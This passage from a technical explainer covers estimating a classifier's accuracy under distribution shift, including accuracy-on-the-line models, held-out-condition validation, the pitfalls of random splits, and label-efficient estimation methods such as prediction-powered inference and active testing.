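Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why accuracies fall on a line. Two classes form round clouds of points with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

If a shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ by $\gamma$, it multiplies this value by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier, so they all stay on one line. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so this movement has little effect. The model covers only linear classifiers, and its line has no intercept, unlike most observed lines. However, it suggests what could cause classifiers to stop falling on one line.

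One cause is noise that affects some features more than others. Suppose two classifiers each use a single feature. For the first, the classes are centred at 1 and −1 with a spread of 0.5, and for the second, at 10 and −10 with a spread of 5. Both are right 97.7% of the time. Noise with a spread of 1 reduces the first classifier's accuracy to 81% and the second's to 97.5%. If the noise were proportional to each feature's spread, both classifiers would lose the same amount of accuracy. Miller and colleagues found this pattern in CIFAR-10. When they added equal noise in all directions, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.44, but when the noise varied in the same way as the images, the $R^2$ was 0.93.

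Pretraining can also move networks off the usual line, because the extra data may contain information about the new conditions. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead. Networks that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 also left the usual line. Fitting one line to a mixture of such networks can therefore give misleading estimates.

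In the worst case, networks with higher accuracy before the shift have lower accuracy after it. Suppose a shop puts 95% of its spoiled peaches on grey trays and 95% of its good ones on white trays. A network that uses only the tray colour is right 95% of the time, while one that uses only the fruit's appearance is right 85% of the time. In a shop that assigns trays at random and has equal numbers of good and spoiled peaches, the first network's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 85%. Choosing the network with the higher held-out accuracy in the first shop would therefore select the one that performs worse in the second.

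Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in real data. They argue that earlier studies could miss them by testing too narrow a selection of networks. Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can eliminate the linear trend or reverse its slope.

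Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) question the tests in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* Researchers use many of these tests to check whether a network relies on shortcuts such as the tray. A test that changes the shortcut enough to lower the accuracy of networks that rely on it should not show a strong positive line, yet most popular tests do. On this view, the many clean lines partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to study. This weakens the case for expecting a line in a new hospital or factory, where a shortcut may well stop working. The criticism does not affect Recht and colleagues' result, because they were trying to reproduce the original conditions.

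Some warning signs are visible without labels. The clearest is a poor fit of the agreement line, as with the tissue images. Others are pretrained networks that form a separate group, and a change in the inputs, such as sensor noise, that affects some features much more than others. It is also a warning sign if networks with similar held-out accuracy often disagree in the new conditions, because they cannot all be right. Agreement is harder to interpret, because if every network in the comparison has learned to rely on the tray, they will agree in the new shop and all be wrong about the same peaches.

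## Checking a measure before relying on it

Checking whether a measure will work in new conditions requires labelled data. Many developers have such data from several past conditions, such as different factories or cities. They can treat one of these conditions as new, use the measure to predict the network's performance there, and then use the labels to see how far off the prediction was.

### Holding out one condition at a time

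The check goes as follows:

1. Sort the labelled data by condition, keeping everything from one factory together.
2. Set one whole condition aside. Keep it out of training, and also out of the data used to choose thresholds, temperatures or fitted lines.
3. Train the network on the remaining conditions.
4. Compute the measure for the held-out condition without using its labels, and write down the predicted performance.
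5. Use the labels to find the observed performance, and subtract it from the prediction.
6. Repeat until every condition has had its turn.
7. Report the average error, the largest error and the direction of each error.

Here is an invented example, in which a network detects faults in machines at five factories:

| Factory | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 90% | 2 points too low |
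| B | 85% | 82% | 3 points too high |
| C | 91% | 90% | 1 point too high |
| D | 80% | 84% | 4 points too low |
| E | 83% | 68% | 15 points too high |

The average error is 5 points, but if the system needs 75% accuracy, a developer relying on the measure would have approved the network for factory E, where it reaches only 68%. Whether the measure is safe to use therefore depends on the 15-point error rather than the average. To guard against another error of that size, the developer would have to require a predicted accuracy of 90%. Only factory C would then pass, although the network is accurate enough for A, B and D as well.

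The direction of an error matters because predictions that are too high are the dangerous ones. The predictions here are 2.6 points too high on average, but subtracting that from each one does not help much, because the prediction for factory E would still be 12.4 points too high.

Each network in this check has trained on four factories instead of five, so it differs slightly from the one that goes into service. If retraining is impractical, the developer can keep one network fixed and check the measure only on conditions that network has never seen.

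### Why a random split hides the problem

Suppose the developer pools the data from all five factories and splits them at random. The parts would be so alike, as were the random halves that O'Brien and colleagues used, that a measure that just repeated the ordinary held-out accuracy would look excellent.

A random split also makes the network itself look better than it is. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues measured this effect in networks that detect damaged bearings from their vibrations (*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, 2025). Each bearing has its own vibration pattern, so a network can learn to recognise individual bearings and remember which were faulty.

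Holding out bearings normally leaves fewer of them for training, which could itself reduce performance. To rule this out, the researchers kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test recordings. The table gives the average AUROC (guessing gives 0.5) over 20 splits of a collection from Paderborn University, for three ways of presenting the vibrations to the network.

| Test recordings | Raw signal | Frequencies | Envelope spectrum |
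|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Training bearings, new operating condition | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Training bearings and conditions, repeated measurement | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unused last quarter of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the raw signal as input, the same networks were almost perfect on repeated measurements but barely better than chance on new bearings. How the data is split into training and test sets also affects design choices. The envelope spectrum, which brings out repeated impacts, was clearly the best input for new bearings, but a developer who tested only on new operating conditions would have chosen the signal's frequencies instead.

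The second row shows that holding out a whole condition is not enough if another condition will also change. A test with a new load but the same bearings is fair only if the bearings will stay the same in use. Vieira and colleagues hold out bearings because they assume maintenance crews will replace them. They also checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by a condition such as load, and one gave no details. Seventeen reported results of at least 97%.

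Goodarzi, Schütze and Schneider (2025), in *Domain shifts in industrial condition monitoring*, compared random splits with held-out groups on seven machine-monitoring and sensor tasks. All their models were nearly perfect on five tasks with random splits, but with held-out groups only a few were, and on only two tasks. Accuracy fell the most, almost to the level of random guessing, when a model had to predict the wear of an electromechanical axis from sound recordings of a device that was not in its training data.

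One of the two tasks that still looked easy used the Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset, with motor load as the held-out group. But the dataset contains recordings of each bearing at all four loads, so every test bearing was also in the training data. When Vieira and colleagues held out bearings from the same dataset, their neural network's AUROC was only 0.63 to 0.75, depending on the input.

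Maps have a similar problem because places close together tend to be alike. *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest that predicts forest biomass. The model seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass in a standard random test, but it explained almost none when the tests accounted for the similarity between neighbouring places.

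Holding out whole regions can also make a model look worse than it is. Wadoux and colleagues argued in 2021 that this approach tests the model on places much further from the training data than most places on the map. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, accept part of this criticism. They report that random splits work well when training locations are spread randomly over the map, and that spatial splits suit predictions for a new region, but most maps fall between these two cases.

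One solution is to make the test as hard as the intended use. Suppose three places on the map are 10, 20 and 30 km from their nearest training locations, but a random split tests the model at distances of 1, 2 and 3 km. The two sets of distances differ by 9, 18 and 27 km, and the average difference, 18 km, is called the Wasserstein distance. K-nearest-neighbour distance matching chooses the groups to hold out so that this average is as small as possible.

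The same principle applies to factories and hospitals. If the network will be used at a new hospital with a scanner model that appears in the training data, the developer should hold out hospitals whose scanner model is also used by hospitals left in the training data. Holding out every hospital with that model would test a harder shift than the one expected.

### Conditions are the sample

A million images from five cities provide only five observations of how well a measure works in a new city. More images from those cities make the observed accuracy in each one more precise, but give no information about a sixth. Similarly, Vieira and colleagues had 1,360 Paderborn recordings, but from only 17 bearings. Their result for the raw signal had a standard deviation of 0.18 across the 20 splits, so it depended heavily on which bearings they held out.

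With so few observations, the largest past error is not a reliable upper limit. Suppose the five factories and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the six is equally likely. Each factory then has the same chance of producing the largest error, so the chance that the next error exceeds 15 points, the largest so far, is 1 in 6. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 would require checking the measure in 19 factories beforehand. This calculation also can't be used to estimate how much larger the next error might be.

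Exchangeability is a strong assumption. If all nine conditions were dry and the next is snowy, the 1 in 10 figure no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if the developer used the nine errors to choose between measures or adjust a threshold, because the chosen version will tend to fit those nine unusually well. Two factories with the same machines and the same supplier may provide little more evidence than one.

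Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, argue that averages also mislead when researchers compare training methods by their error rates in held-out conditions. To estimate the highest error rate in any condition, they propose

$$\text{worst} + \frac{\text{worst} - \text{best}}{N-2}$$

where $N$ is the number of held-out conditions. At the five factories, the network's error rates were 10%, 18%, 10%, 16% and 32%. The average is 17%, but this formula gives 32 + 22/3, or about 39%.

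Researchers tested their formula on coloured digits under 101 conditions, which differed in how strongly colour was linked to the correct answer. They ranked 14 training methods using a few of these conditions, then compared the ranking with each method's highest error over all 101. The formula gave a better ranking than the average did in all 12 set-ups, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.91, compared with −0.46 to 0.72 for the average. The negative value came from a set-up in which five of the six available conditions were alike and one was very different.

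The formula still works only if the observed conditions include one close to the worst. If one condition in a hundred is catastrophic, a random sample of five will contain no catastrophic condition 95% of the time, and no calculation based on that sample can correct for this.

### What a measure has to beat

An average error of 5 points means little without a comparison. The simplest rival is the ordinary held-out accuracy, unchanged. Another is the average accuracy observed in the earlier conditions, which needs no information about the new one. The third is a small random sample of labels from the new condition. If the fault detector's ordinary held-out accuracy is 92% for every factory, the comparison comes to:

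| Prediction | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out accuracy | 9.2 points | 24 points |
| Average of the other four factories | 7.8 points | 18.5 points |
| The measure | 5 points | 15 points |
| 100 random labels from the factory | About 3 points | Rarely above 10 points |

The measure is better than the two alternatives that need nothing from the new factory, so it contains useful information. But someone who can label 100 recordings from that factory would do better to label them.

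For a random sample of $n$ labels and an accuracy of $a$, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of about 8 points either way, and 400 give about 4. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so a margin of 2 points takes about 1,500. These margins assume that the labelled examples are independent. In one of Vieira and colleagues' test sets, up to 240 segments came from 24 recordings, and segments of the same recording were often so alike that they received nearly the same score. The effective sample was therefore much closer to 24 than to 240.

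Ordinary held-out accuracy is harder to beat when the task is to choose between networks, as the 2026 CIFAR-10 benchmark also showed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a set of tests on seven image collections, each divided into several conditions. They withheld one condition at a time, trained networks on the others with 20 random combinations of settings, and compared three ways of choosing the best combination.

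The first way uses ordinary held-out accuracy in the training conditions. Leave-one-domain-out selection instead hides each training condition in turn, averages the accuracies on the hidden ones, and retrains the winner on all of them. The last way uses labels from the test condition. The researchers included it only for comparison, since a developer would not have those labels. The table gives the accuracy that standard training then reached in the new condition:

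| Settings chosen by | Coloured digits | Average of the other six | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out accuracy | 52.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out selection | 34.2% | 68.7% | 63.8% |
| Labels from the test condition | 58.5% | 70.7% | 68.9% |

Leave-one-domain-out selection did slightly worse than selection by ordinary held-out accuracy on most collections and much worse on the coloured digits, where the chosen networks did worse than a coin flip. That collection has only three conditions, so with one hidden for the test and another for selection, the networks had to learn from a single condition. Colour is also a misleading clue there, because its relation to the answer changes between conditions.

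This shows that a handful of held-out conditions may be too few for choosing between 20 combinations of settings, but it does not justify checking a measure on a random split. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also warn against concluding that ordinary held-out accuracy is the right way to choose, because labels from the test condition led to better choices.

### Combining a measure with a few labels

A developer with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled inputs need not choose between the labels and the measure. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the labels to correct the measure. Let $m(x)$ be the measure's estimate of the probability that the network is right about input $x$, such as its confidence. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the network is right about labelled input $i$ and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde x_j$ and $n$ labelled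 ones, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_i - m(x_i)\bigr)$$

Suppose the average confidence is 90% on the unlabelled inputs and 89% on the labelled ones, and the network gets 78% of the labelled ones right. Average confidence is 11 points too high on the labelled inputs, so the estimated accuracy is 90% − 11% = 79%. As long as the labelled inputs are a random sample from the new condition, this estimate is right on average, even if the confidence measure is badly biased.

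How much the measure helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A refined version of the method gives less weight to a poor measure. With the best weight and very many unlabelled inputs, $n$ labels are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

ordinary ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $m$ and being right. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 labels do the work of 110. At 0.5 they do the work of 133, and at 0.8 the work of 278. A distance between whole datasets gives every input the same value, so it cancels out of the formula and leaves only the accuracy on the labelled sample.

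The gains in practice have been modest. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50% in experiments with GPT-4. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a model used as a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

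Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the measure to choose which inputs to label. It selects more of the inputs that seem likely to reveal errors, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

Suppose a network is confident about 90% of photographs and doubtful about 10%, and is wrong about 2% of the confident group and 50% of the doubtful group, so its true error rate is 6.8%. Estimating that rate from 100 labelled photographs chosen at random gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Labelling 50 chosen at random from each group, and giving each photograph from the confident group nine times as much weight, reduces the standard error to 1.9 points. Simple random sampling would need about 170 labels to match that.

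Taking 50 labels from each group helps only if the measure is roughly right about where the errors are. If the network is actually wrong about 20% of the photographs in the confident group, the standard error is 5.1 points with this method and 4.2 when the photographs to label are chosen at random. The estimate is still right on average, but it is less precise because half of the labels come from a small group that contains few of the errors.

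Active testing used to require a lot of computation for large models, because a second model had to help choose which test inputs to label and be updated as the labels came in. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) that the second model can be smaller than the one being tested and doesn't need updating.

Both methods can detect a concept shift because their labels come from the new condition. At the jam maker's shop, where every measure that used no labels failed, a few dozen labelled peaches would show that the network is wrong about the spotted ones.

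### Which score supports which decision

To choose a network, a developer needs the measure to rank the candidates correctly within a single condition. The relevant scores are the sign-error and the normalised regret, computed in each held-out condition.

If a developer uses a measure to set a limit of use, such as "only where predicted accuracy is at least 85%", the predicted percentages must be correct. The developer should therefore judge the measure by its largest overestimate of accuracy. A limit based on distance, such as the boundary of an applicability domain, also needs checking, by comparing the network's errors inside the boundary with the errors that the system can tolerate.

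An alarm only has to separate good conditions from bad ones, so the relevant scores are its rates of missed problems and false alarms. For one network tested on scientific papers from later years, the threshold method's estimates were far from the true accuracy but closely followed its rises and falls. They might have worked well for an alarm, though they would have been a poor basis for a limit of use.

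At the five factories, an alarm set to ring when predicted accuracy falls below 75% would not have rung, even at factory E. An alarm set at 84% would have rung at D and E, with one false alarm and no missed problem. But the 84% threshold was chosen after seeing these results, so only testing at further factories can show whether it works.

### Warning signs in use

Passing the check is evidence only about the network, the version of the measure and the group of conditions tested. A developer who retrains the network, replaces a sensor or changes the labelling rules should repeat the check.

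Some problems appear in the inputs and outputs. The new data may lie further from the training data than any held-out condition did, or the network may suddenly give one answer much more often than before. Two measures that rely on different assumptions, such as confidence and neighbourhood invariance, may also disagree more than they did during the check. None of these signs proves that accuracy has fallen, but each is a reason to label some new data before trusting the prediction.

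Repeated errors in the same direction are another warning sign. If predictions were equally likely to be too high or too low, five in a row would all be too high only about 3% of the time.

A concept shift may not show up in a network's inputs or outputs, so the only protection is to keep labelling a small random sample. Suppose a network's accuracy is normally 80%, and its developer labels 100 new inputs each month and investigates if 72 or fewer answers are right. If accuracy falls to 70%, the developer has about a 70% chance of investigating in the first month. If accuracy stays at 80%, there will be a false alarm in about 3% of months.
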